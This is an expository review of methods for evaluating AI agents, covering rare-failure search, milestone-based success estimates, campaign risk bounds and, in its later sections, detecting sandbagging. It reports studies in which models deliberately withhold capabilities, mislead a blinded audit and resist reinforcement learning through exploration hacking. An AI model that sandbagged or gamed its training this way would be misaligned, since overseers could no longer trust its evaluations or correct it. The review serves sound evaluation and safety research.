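Evaluators of simulated robots and cars chose starting states before language-model agents existed. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body standing. The starting state was the shape of the track or the position of the joints, and a failure was a crash or a fall.

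A typical standing agent fell once in about 110,000 random starts. To have a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, an evaluator would need more than 300,000 attempts, which is more than the agent's whole training had used. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict failures, using records of weaker versions of the same agent from earlier in its training, which had fallen much more often. They then drew many possible starting states, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. The median results were:

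| Agent | Random starts until a failure | Chosen starts until a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 |

For the standing agent, this cut the search from about three days to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The method relies on the final agent failing in similar ways to its predecessors, and Uesato and colleagues say it won't work if the failures look completely different.

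This shortcut is harder to use for finding capabilities, because weaker versions of a model usually succeed less often and so give even fewer examples to learn from. An evaluator would need examples from a stronger model, or from the same model with more help.

### Which states to keep, and how to restore them

An archive that keeps every state soon becomes too large, so Go-Explore groups similar states into cells. The 2019 version shrank each screen to a greyscale image of 11 by 8 pixels and put screens with the same image in one cell. The search wastes time on trivial differences if there are too many cells and throws away states that matter if there are too few. For an agent attacking a network, an evaluator might group states by which machines the agent controls and which passwords it has, and ignore the exact wording of its notes.

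A state that looks unpromising may still lead to the solution. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore gave every cell a nonzero chance of being chosen, and Nakash and colleagues cycled through their conversations instead of favouring those that had failed. An evaluator who saves only states with visible progress can end up on the wrong branch. In the 0.6/0.4 example from the first section, a thousand continuations from the dead end would all fail, although 40% of full runs at temperature 1 succeed. A hundred failures from one saved state put an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate from that state, but not on the success rate from the start.

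How well an evaluator can restore a state depends on what the agent has been acting on. A simulator or a small database can be copied exactly. On the web, *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) approximates the state by reopening the nearest saved address and repeating the remaining actions. If each repeated action has a 2% chance of having a different effect, ten of them will fail to restore the state about 18% of the time. The model may then fail because the page is broken, which makes it look less capable than it is. Changes left by an earlier agent can make a later one look more capable than it is. In AISI's cybersecurity challenge, later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind.

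To draw new samples from a saved state, the evaluator also needs a new random seed. If the evaluator restores the saved seed and changes nothing else, the model may repeat its earlier continuation.

Some agents deliberately keep information when they return to an earlier state. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), a computer-using agent tries an action, sees that it leads to the wrong place, and goes back with a note of what it learned. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) does the same in a puzzle with hidden mines, where the notes list the mines the agent has already hit. The agent then resumes with knowledge that no first-time player could have. A success rate measured this way overstates how often someone who can't undo a mistake would succeed. It may be about right for an attacker who practises on a private copy of the target's software.

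The evaluator also has to decide how much randomness to add after returning to a state. Each of Go-Explore's random actions had a 95% chance of repeating the previous one, so the player moved in one direction for a while instead of back and forth. Random tokens would be gibberish, so a language model's variety must come from its own sampling, perhaps at a higher temperature, or from changes to its input. Nakash and colleagues changed only the customer's message, not the agent's settings, so the failures they found are the agent's ordinary responses to unusual customers.

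### Finding a behaviour and measuring how often it occurs

Suppose an evaluator samples 20 continuations from the start, keeps the most promising one, and samples 20 more from there, for four rounds in all. After 80 partial runs, the model completes a dangerous task. If only one continuation in 20 was good enough at each stage, ordinary runs would follow a path like this about once in 160,000 attempts. This shows that the model can complete the task, but not that it would succeed in 1 of every 80 ordinary runs.

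The Gravitar scores in the table above show a similar gap. The best paths averaged 13,385 points when the game always responded in the same way, but the trained policy averaged 7,588 when the game included randomness. On most of the other games, the trained policy scored higher than the best paths, so search can find paths that are robust enough to repeat.

An evaluator can sometimes use importance sampling to estimate from the search results how often an agent would fail in ordinary use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary starting states is difficult, and the agent fails in 20% of the difficult states and never in the others. If the evaluator starts half of all tests from difficult states, the agent will fail in 10% of tests. Difficult states are 500 times as common in the tests as in ordinary use, so each failure should count for 1/500. This gives a failure rate of 0.02%, which is the true rate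 (20% of 1 in 1,000).

Uesato and colleagues used it to estimate how often their standing agent fell. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 attempts, compared with 510,000 for random starts. The best way to choose the starting states depends on the goal. To find one failure quickly, the evaluator should keep testing the state with the highest risk. To estimate the rate, they should draw states in proportion to

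(ordinary probability of the state) × √(chance of failure from it),

which spreads the tests over everything that might go wrong. If the predictor gives some failing states far too little weight, a limited test will often miss them and the estimated rate will be too low.

Importance sampling requires the evaluator to know how likely each state is in ordinary use. The evaluator can know this if they drew the states from a known distribution, or forced a token whose probability they can read from the model's output. Nobody knows how often real customers would write the messages that DIVERT produces, so importance sampling can't convert its failures into a failure rate for deployment. Prepared states have the same problem, and estimating performance on the whole task also requires knowing how likely the model is to reach those states by itself.

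The ordinary frequency matters more to some users of a model than to others. A company whose agent answers each customer once needs to know the failure rate, and may tolerate a failure that occurs once in 160,000 conversations. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can save, restore and branch just as the evaluator did, so 80 partial runs is a fair estimate of the effort they would need, provided they can also recognise which continuations are worth keeping.

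## Can success from intermediate states be turned into an estimate for the whole task?

If every successful run must pass the same stages in the same order, an evaluator can estimate the success rate of a full run by multiplying the success rates of the stages. For the five-step task in the previous section, this gives an estimate of 1 in 3,125 without the evaluator having to see a full run succeed.

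Phuong and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, proposed this for dangerous-capability evaluations in 2024. In their milestone method, the evaluator divides the task into milestones, starts the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, and runs it several times from there. With milestones M_1 to M_n, the estimate is

P(M_1) × P(M_2 given M_1) × … × P(M_n given M_(n−1)).

Here P(M_2 given M_1) is the chance that an agent passes the second milestone once it has passed the first. For tasks where the agent gets stuck at a milestone, the team proposed a fallback called expert best-of-N, in which a human expert picks each of the agent's moves from several candidates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared both methods with full runs and found that they tend to underestimate agents' capabilities.

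### What multiplying gains

Suppose a task has two milestones with a 5% success rate each, so that 1 full run in 400 succeeds. If an evaluator makes 100 full runs, there is a 78% chance that none succeeds, and only about five will get past the first milestone. If the evaluator instead makes 100 attempts at each milestone, which takes about the same compute when each is half the task, the chance of an estimate of zero falls to about 1%. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points.

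Højmark and colleagues prove that the multiplied estimate never varies more than the direct one, provided that each milestone gets as many attempts as there would have been full runs. The proof comes down to the inequality

the sum of (1/p_i − 1) ≤ 1/p − 1,

where p_i is the success rate at milestone i and p is the product of all of them. This always holds. 1/p is the product of the terms 1 + (1/p_i − 1), and multiplying these out gives 1, plus the sum on the left, plus further terms that can't be negative. (The proof uses an approximation for the variance of a product, but the exact formula leads to the same conclusion.)

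Subset simulation, a rare-event method that Au and Beck introduced in 2001, applies the same idea to engineering failures. To estimate how often random loads would break a bridge, an engineer might simulate 1,000 loads and keep the 100 that strain it most. The lowest strain among those 100 becomes the first level. The engineer then makes small random changes to the 100 loads to produce 1,000 new ones, rejecting any change that takes the strain below that level. The 100 new loads that strain the bridge most set the next level in the same way. If 200 of the 1,000 loads produced after the third level break the bridge, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

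In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied subset simulation to language models. Prompts took the place of loads, and in one experiment the length of the answer took the place of strain. They could estimate the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers say the results don't estimate how often such answers would occur in deployment.

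This step is harder with a half-finished agent run. A small change to a load gives another plausible load, but a small change to an agent's files and messages may give a state that the agent would never reach. The milestone method omits the step. Phuong and colleagues started attempts at a milestone from a human-written solution to the earlier milestones, whereas Højmark and colleagues started each attempt from a randomly chosen run in which the agent itself had passed the previous milestone. The disadvantage of reusing runs is that many attempts may share a few starting states. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method related to subset simulation that also copies the surviving samples, but then alters the copies so that they differ.

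### Two ways to grade the same runs

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, such as debugging a program or following clues through a series of folders. The agents used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1. For each task, the researchers made 100 full runs and 100 attempts at each milestone.

They graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone, in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The results, with the upper end of each estimate's 97.5% confidence interval in brackets, were:

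| Task | Full runs, strict grading | Milestone estimate | Full runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a program twice | 1% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 3% |
| Debugging a program | 30% | 36% (45%) | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 20% | 18% (23%) | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 67% (75%) | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 38% | 32% (40%) | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 39% (48%) | 79% |
| Food sales | 73% | 77% (84%) | 95% |
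| Fibonacci number | 27% | 25% (33%) | 29% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 56% (65%) | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95% (97%) | 96% |

Under strict grading the estimates were close, and only the first task's success rate was outside its interval. Under outcome grading, seven of the ten success rates were above their intervals. Two of these, for marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, were above by less than two points, which could be chance, because a success rate from 100 runs has a standard error of about four points. Chance can't explain the results for the scavenger hunt or the freon task, where the estimates were 35 to 40 points too low.

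The strict and outcome figures come from the same runs, so in the freon task about a third of all runs reached the right answer without passing every milestone as prescribed. In one task, the researchers expected the model to calculate in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. In another, an agent that had failed a milestone could still guess the value it needed from twelve possibilities. An agent may also do the steps in a different order, or solve a milestone but not submit the result.

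The true success rate is the chance of succeeding by the prescribed route plus the chance of succeeding by any other route. If these are 10% and 15%, an evaluator who tests only the prescribed milestones will get an estimate near 10%, although 25% of full runs succeed. More attempts narrow the confidence interval around 10%, which makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that were as sequential as possible, so the bias is probably larger on open-ended tasks. An attacker who faces a password prompt might steal the password, guess it or find a flaw that makes it unnecessary. Evaluators can reduce the problem by defining a milestone as a result, such as administrator access to a machine, and accepting any way of achieving it. They will still miss attacks that never need that access.

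### How the starting state changes the estimate

The first task in the table shows that the choice of starting state can raise or lower an estimate. Only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven solutions were poor. Attempts at the second milestone that started from those seven runs led to an overall estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The strict success rate was 1%, but this is an uncertain reference because it rests on one success.

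The multiplication is correct only if each success rate is an average over the states the agent actually reaches. Suppose half of the runs that pass a milestone leave tidy files and half leave messy ones, and the agent passes the next milestone 80% of the time from tidy files and 20% of the time from messy ones. The correct factor is then 50%, but an evaluator who prepares a tidy state by hand will measure 80%. If this happens at four milestones, the estimate for the whole task will be about 6.6 times too high.

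In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give evidence that an error-free history can help a model. They asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list, and edited the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less often the models got the hundredth turn right. Models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, so it may matter less for current systems. The task was also much simpler than anything in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

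A prepared state may also contain messages attributed to the model that it didn't write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted answers that went against a model's usual preferences and then asked whether the model had written them. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing the inserted text in 9–35% of cases, depending on where it was, and never denied writing its own. Models also often returned to their usual answer without saying anything was wrong. In longer records of programming work, how well models recognised inserted text depended partly on hidden formatting tags left by the evaluation software. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether models solve fewer tasks after recognising such text, so the effect on a milestone estimate is unknown.

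Multiplying the stages' success rates can give a wrong estimate for the whole task even when each rate is accurate. *FORTIS* (2026) measures how often agents choose the right skill for a request and, separately, how often they choose the right tools once they have the right skill. The product of the two rates is below 15% for all ten models. *FORTIS* calls this an optimistic upper bound because errors in the first stage could cause more in the second, but the true rate could be higher. If an agent always succeeds at both stages on half of all requests and always fails at both on the other half, each stage has a 50% success rate and the product is 25%, but the agent completes 50% of requests.

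When full runs succeed less often than the product predicts, the cause may also be how the model approaches a long task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses results on subtasks to predict how well an agent would do on a larger task if it made full use of its abilities, then compares that prediction with the agent's actual performance. An evaluator can't tell from the gap alone whether the prepared states were too easy or the model didn't apply its abilities to the whole task.

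Recording milestones during full runs avoids the need for prepared states. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a security task in which an agent has to find a piece of information, complete other steps and then use the information again. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually finished the task once it had found the information, but it seemed bad at using it again because many of its failed runs had never found it. A hint about how to contact the services involved raised the share of runs that found the information to 95.4%, compared with 65.5% for a message of the same length with no useful content.

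With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint had the opposite effect, and finding the information no longer reliably predicted success. So an evaluator can't assume that a new model will get stuck where its predecessor did, or reuse the old model's success rates for the stages that seemed easy. Full runs still have the drawback that few of them reach the late stages of a hard task.

### Why expert best-of-N gives low estimates

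If an agent fails every attempt at one milestone, the product is zero, even if success is merely rare. Expert best-of-N is supposed to provide a more useful figure. At each step the model writes several candidates for its next move, and software sorts them by the probability that the model gives them. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first candidate that seems to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the step contributes a factor of

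1 ÷ (i × (i + 1)).

The factor is 1/2 for the first candidate, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third, and the fractions add up to 1 over an infinite list. Phuong and colleagues assumed that these were the probabilities of the expert picking each position, so a less expected choice counts as more help. They measured the help as log2(i × (i + 1)) bits for the candidate in position i, which is one bit for the first candidate and about 3.6 for the third. Each bit halves the estimated success rate.

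The factor is never more than 1/2, even if every candidate would have worked. If a task has five trivial steps and the agent almost always completes it, the estimate is still at most (1/2)^5, or 1/32. In the repeated-doubling task, the agent had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it, for eight submissions in total. Højmark and colleagues found that 96% of full runs succeeded, while expert best-of-N gave an estimate of 0.4%. Picking the first candidate at all eight steps would give about the same figure, since (1/2)^8 is 1/256. For the freon task, the method gave 0.2%, compared with 58% under strict grading and 91% under outcome grading. The estimates were too low on all ten tasks.

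The factor is supposed to correct for the expert's choices, as the weights do in importance sampling. But at a step where 90% of the candidates make progress, the factor should be close to 1.

No formula can correct the estimates afterwards. Suppose an evaluator adds steps to an easy task that require the agent to print "hello world". Each step adds at least one bit of apparent help but hardly changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task will have as many bits as a very hard one, and a formula based only on the bits will predict the same success rate for both.

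The factor could also be too high at some steps. If only one of 16 candidates makes progress but it is listed first, the factor is 1/2, when 1/16 would be closer to the truth. A short message could easily come first, because a longer message's probability is the product of more token probabilities.

Alternatively, the expert can count how many candidates would make progress and use that share as the factor. With nine useful candidates out of ten at each of five steps, the estimate is 0.9^5, or 59%, instead of about 3%. This takes even more of the expert's time. It also assumes that an agent can never recover from a move the expert rejects, which would make the estimate too low. An expert who always continues from the best candidate may make it too high.

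### What a failed attempt erases

Even an accurate success rate for one run isn't enough to estimate the chance of success over a campaign, the whole series of attempts that a user could make. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that for agents with a "clean sheet", meaning they have failed every attempt at every milestone, this risk depends heavily on how much progress each failed attempt erases.

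Suppose an attack has four steps. In a full reset, the defenders notice every mistake and lock the agent out, so each failure sends it back to the first step. In full retention, the agent works on a private copy of the target and saves its progress, so after a failure it has to repeat only the step that failed.

Let k be the number of steps, p the success rate at each of them, and B the number of attempts in the campaign, where an attempt is one try at one step. Under full reset, the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a streak can end at roughly B different points, each with probability p^k, so the chance of completing the task is about

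B × p^k.

Under full retention, the successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k ÷ k! ways to place them, so the chance is about

(B × p)^k ÷ k!.

These approximations hold when B is large and p is small, provided that B × p^k is also small under full reset and B × p is small under full retention. Many real tasks fall between the two rules, because the agent keeps its progress at some points and loses it at others. With four steps, a 1% success rate at each and 100 attempts, the chances are:

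| What a failure erases | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| All progress | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Progress since the start or the halfway point | about 1 in 21,000 |
| Nothing | about 1 in 54 |

(The last figure is exact to rounding. The approximation would give 1 in 24, because B × p is 1 here and therefore not small.)

### From forty failures to a limit on a campaign

Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. As with a single task, the evaluator can rule out only success rates that would make this many failures unlikely. Among the rates that remain, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when the rates are equal. If each rate is p, forty failures have probability (1 − p)^40, which is 2.5% at p = 8.8%. So at 97.5% confidence, the chance of passing all four in a row could be as high as 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600.

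Multiplying a separate limit for each milestone gives a much weaker limit. Ten failures in ten attempts at one milestone are consistent with a success rate of up to 31% at the same confidence level, so the limit for all four is 0.31^4, or about 1 in 110. But if all four rates were really 31%, forty failures in a row would happen less than once in two million tests.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts a campaign can contain before its chance of success might exceed 1%. Under full reset, a streak of four can't end before the fourth attempt, so the chance of success in B attempts is at most (B − 3) × 0.088^4, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. This bound is slightly higher than necessary because it doesn't account for the attempts that broken streaks use up. A computer-assisted proof, which checked more than a million regions covering the possible success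 rates, raises the limit to 185 attempts. Under full retention, the same forty failures support a limit of only 10 attempts.

More failures help much more under full reset, as these limits for a campaign risk of 1% show:

| Failures in the evaluation | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 at each of 4 milestones | 15 | 6 |
| 10 at each of 4 milestones | 169 | 10 |
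| 20 at each of 4 milestones | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 at each of 4 milestones | 37,061 | 37 |
| 10 at each of 6 milestones | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the number of failures at each milestone roughly halves the highest success rate that the evaluator can't rule out. With four milestones and full reset, the risk depends on the fourth power of that rate, so the doubling lets the estimate cover roughly sixteen times as many attempts. Under full retention, it covers only about twice as many. To show that the risk over a million attempts is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

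The forty failures come from a real evaluation. Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on a task called "Implement paper", and both failed all ten unguided runs at each of its four milestones. The team reported a success rate below 1 in 2,700, but that figure applies to one complete trial and depends on which success rates they considered plausible beforehand. They made no claim about a campaign. The models are long out of date, so the calculation only illustrates what one can infer from such a record.

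The limits of 169 and 185 count attempts at single steps. The limit under full reset is 166 when counted in complete trials. The two units are nearly equal here because, at an 8.8% success rate, most trials end at the first step and the average trial takes only about 1.1 attempts. On tasks where the agent usually passes the early steps, each trial would include more attempts, so the same limit could allow very different amounts of testing depending on the unit.

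### The transport assumption

These limits hold only if the agent's success rate at each milestone in deployment is no higher than its rate from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the evaluation doesn't test it. It fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if the prepared states are harder than the ones the agent reaches by itself, for instance because they contain a broken tool.

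The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, agents often succeeded without following the milestones, even on tasks chosen to be sequential.

A hidden cause that affects every attempt in a campaign can also break the limit. Suppose one network in ten has a default password that opens every machine, and attempts always succeed on those networks and always fail on others. An evaluator who sets up a new, randomly chosen network for each test will measure a 10% success rate at each milestone. For a task with two milestones, the product is 1%, but an agent that passes the first is certain to pass the second, so the true chance of completing the task in two attempts is 10%. With four milestones, the product falls to 0.01% while the true chance stays at 10%.

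If a cause like this is possible, forty failures across four milestones are no better evidence than forty failed full runs. The agent could still succeed in up to 8.8% of campaigns, nearly nine times the 1% limit that the calculation seemed to guarantee. If the evaluator used the same network for all forty tests, the evidence is even weaker, because nine networks in ten would produce forty failures.

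An evaluator can check whether success at different milestones has a hidden common cause by letting agents that pass one milestone continue to the next, then comparing their success rate with that of agents started from the prepared state. If the agents that continue do much better, the milestones probably share a cause, or the prepared state is harder than the real one. If no agent passes the first milestone, the evaluator would have to make this comparison on an easier task of the same kind and judge whether the result carries over.

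## Can randomness bring out capabilities that a model withholds?

Suppose a model can complete a task in 60% of runs, but usually withholds the ability when it recognises a test. If it withholds in 90% of test runs, its success rate is 6%, and an evaluator who makes 100 runs will almost certainly see a success. If it withholds in all but one in a million test runs, the evaluator would need about five million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a success.

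Drawing more samples from the same policy doesn't help when success has almost no probability under it, so the evaluator has to change the policy itself. Raising the temperature is a weak way to do this because it adds fresh randomness at every token. If the model can withhold its capability at each of ten steps, and the randomness overrides this 10% of the time at each step, about one run in ten billion gets past all ten. A change to the model's parameters lasts for the whole run, so if one such change in ten disables the withholding, one altered model in ten will attempt the task properly.

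### Adding noise to the parameters

Weight noise is a small random change to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. To withhold a skill, a model needs the skill and also the ability to recognise the test and produce a failure instead of its usual answer. The noise might break this second ability and leave the skill mostly intact.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this idea by comparing ordinary models with versions that underperformed because of instructions, incentives or training. They drew the noise from a bell curve and raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, running the test at every level. Above 0.01 the models became incoherent. They repeated this sweep with five sets of noise and calculated an improvement ratio, which is the best score with noise divided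 by the score without it. Some of the ratios were:

| Model and test | Ordinary version | Underperforming version |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school arithmetic | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Llama-3-8B, school arithmetic | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral Large, school arithmetic | 1.08 | 1.52 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |

One sweep was often enough to show a difference. In 61% to 100% of single sweeps, depending on the model, the underperforming version improved more than the ordinary version ever did. These percentages measure how often the noise produced a detectable difference, not how often it restored the full ability.

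A large ratio can also come from a very low starting score. A model that deliberately answers wrongly might get only 5% on questions with four options. Noise that made its answers completely random would raise the score to about 25%, a ratio of 5, without revealing any knowledge. Random guessing can't explain the gains on school arithmetic, where the model has to work out a number.

The most realistic test used Mistral Large, which nobody had told to do badly but which came across information that gave it a reason to. Without noise, it solved 20 of 30 arithmetic problems. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the incentive. If the noise had left the model's accuracy at two thirds, it would get a perfect score at most about once in 190,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation even across 500 noisy versions.

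This was the only case Tice and colleagues had in which the model was not deliberately instructed or trained to underperform. They also warn that on harder work, such as software engineering, noise may destroy the model's skill before it disrupts the withholding.

### Noise can improve honest models too

Tice and colleagues assumed that noise would rarely improve a model much if it was already showing its true capabilities. They concluded that a large improvement is a sign of sandbagging, even without an honest model for comparison. Later work on ordinary models contradicts their assumption.

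In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on reasoning tasks. The share of copies that beat the original rose steadily with model size and exceeded half on some tasks. They measured these shares at a noise level of 0.005, in the middle of the range that Tice and colleagues had tested. The improved copies were mostly specialists, so a copy that was better at mathematics might be worse at chemistry.

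One method makes thousands of randomly changed copies of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on training problems, and has those 50 vote on each answer. With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 86.7% on school arithmetic. Of that score, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but written in a format the grader rejected, and another 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. A single copy usually did much worse than the vote of 50, so the score overstates what one random change can achieve.

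Gan and Isola think sandbagging can't explain their results. The method also improved OLMo3-7B, whose training data and methods are public, so researchers can check that nobody deliberately trained it to underperform.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports similar gains without changing the parameters. The method adds a random number to each token's score, keeps those numbers fixed throughout the answer, and decodes greedily. Unlike a change in temperature, this can alter which token ranks first. The result casts doubt on Gan and Isola's view that the model's parameters are surrounded by hidden specialists, since a consistent change to the token scores may be enough to produce the gains.

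A rise in score under noise shows that the model can do better than the original test suggested, but it doesn't show that the model was withholding anything.

A failure to improve is also weak evidence that a model isn't withholding a capability. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 300 random changes to each of 18 models, kept the 20 that did best on one set of questions and measured those on another. This produced versions that were better at school arithmetic for 12 of the models, but for three of the behaviours tested, no model had an improved version. The paper's explanation is that some behaviours appear across a wide range of nearby parameter values and others only in a narrow range, which random changes will usually miss. If only a very specific change would disable the withholding, an evaluator could try hundreds of random ones and see no improvement.

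### A blinded test of detection

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, report a contest between two teams of researchers, led by AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other team, the auditors, had to identify those two without knowing how any of the models was made. Some of the models had harmless quirks meant to mislead the auditors, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

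After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and missed Cedar, one of the two that withheld capabilities. They recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment because its mistakes looked ordinary.

The auditors had relied mainly on reading test records and changing the prompts. Changing the prompts misled them because many prompts, including irrelevant text, raised the honest models' scores as much as those of the models that withheld capabilities. The auditors' expectations also misled them. One honest model, Yew, was small but padded with layers that did nothing, and the auditors found its poor results suspicious because they expected more from a model as large as Yew appeared to be.

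In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They correctly identified Cedar as withholding capabilities and cleared one of the honest models. However, they stopped suspecting Oak, which was also withholding and which they had previously classified correctly. Their final score was two out of five.

Their most effective technique was to train a model repeatedly on a single example of a stronger model solving one of the test questions. The contest's organisers could check the results because the two withholding models performed normally when the prompt contained a password, which the auditors didn't have. Some of the scores were:

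| Model and test | Before training | With password | After training on one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (withholds), hacking challenges | 31% | 58% | 59% |
| Cedar (withholds), science questions | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Oak (withholds), hacking challenges | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Baobab (honest), science questions | 55% | – | 65% |
| Baobab (honest), tic-tac-toe | 28% | – | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (honest), general reasoning | 61% | – | 71% |

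Training on one example brought both withholding models at least up to their performance with the password. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, so the result for those challenges comes from an analysis after the contest.

The table also shows how training can make a model look more capable, or more deceptive, than it was. Oak gained 36 points from training but had been withholding only 13 points. Baobab's result at tic-tac-toe is weak evidence of its skill, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could win by repeating the moves in the example. The researchers also chose the stage of training that scored highest on the test itself, which favours lucky results.

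When a model withheld its capabilities on only some tasks, the training example had to match the task. Cedar withheld its capabilities on many kinds of task, and training it on one science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. Oak withheld its capabilities only on the hacking challenges, and training it on examples from other tasks hardly helped. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore either model's performance.

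After the contest, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers also tried weight noise. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model withheld capabilities and 1.04 where it performed normally. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. At a ratio of 1.09, Oak's 28% on the hacking challenges would rise to about 31%, compared with 64% after training.

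The large ratios in the 2024 study therefore don't hold for every model that withholds capabilities. Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise can't distinguish sandbagging from ordinary poor elicitation. They suspect that the effect of noise reflects poor elicitation in general, which would fit Gan and Isola's results, but say their experiments leave this unclear.

The contest shows that these detection methods can fail. It had only one team of auditors, and both withholding models came from the same original model, so it doesn't show how often the methods would fail on other models.

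### When reinforcement learning sees no successes

For some tasks, nobody can write a good example to train on. An evaluator who can still judge the results might use reinforcement learning, but this method can only learn from what the model tries.

In GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt then receives a training signal of

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

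If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, none differs from the average and the rewards provide no signal. With groups of eight and a success rate of 5%, about a third of the groups contain a success. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one group in 12,500 does, so reinforcement learning fails for the same reason as repeated sampling: successes are too rare.

Exploration hacking is when a model strategically avoids certain actions during training to influence the result. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model could resist reinforcement learning, using versions of Qwen3-14B that avoided success on particular tasks.

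On one set of programming problems, one model passed about 65% of the tests normally and about 20% when it withheld its ability. Reinforcement learning doubled or tripled the score of a version that withheld less firmly, but hardly improved one that withheld firmly. On questions about hazardous biology, another model became less accurate in the situations where it withheld, even though the training rewarded accuracy, but it improved in other situations.

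Jang and colleagues found that partial credit makes this kind of resistance harder. If a programming problem has ten tests, two failed attempts may pass different numbers of them and earn different rewards, so the algorithm can reinforce the better one. Evaluators who use reinforcement learning for elicitation should therefore reward partial progress where possible.

Weight noise worked better here than in AISI's contest. The researchers used three sets of noise on the programming problems. When the model was performing normally, its accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, but when it was withholding, its accuracy rose at moderate noise levels before collapsing. Another language model could also distinguish the withholding model from weaker honest ones by reading only their programs and short justifications. These models may have been unusually easy to catch because they reasoned openly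 about underperforming.

Training on correct examples quickly recovered the withheld skills. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 80% to 98% in ten training steps, and the programming skill returned within about 100 steps. The programming examples came from a smaller model, and the larger model's final score matched its score when it wasn't withholding. This suggests that the training restored an existing skill rather than taught a new one. The researchers present the result as a basic check, because an evaluator may not have correct examples for a truly dangerous task.

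They also tested whether leading models would behave this way without special training. When told only that they were in training, most models answered honestly or withheld harmful information for safety reasons. When the prompt also included a motive and a strategy for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and by about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In another experiment, twelve models had access to files containing information about their training. A language-model judge classified 18% to 23% of attempts as exploration hacking, depending on how much the files revealed. These tests measured single attempts, so they don't show that any of the models could sustain exploration hacking throughout training. Newer models may behave differently.

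### When does failed elicitation limit the risk?

Suppose an evaluator trains a model on correct examples, then runs it 1,000 times, and it fails every time. The failures put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the trained model's success rate, but they don't show whether the training would have brought out a withheld ability.

If the evaluator initially put the chance that the model had the ability at 30%, and the elicitation would reveal an existing ability 90% of the time, a failed elicitation lowers that chance to about 4%. If the elicitation would reveal it only half the time, the chance is still about 18%. Another thousand runs of the same trained model would hardly change either figure.

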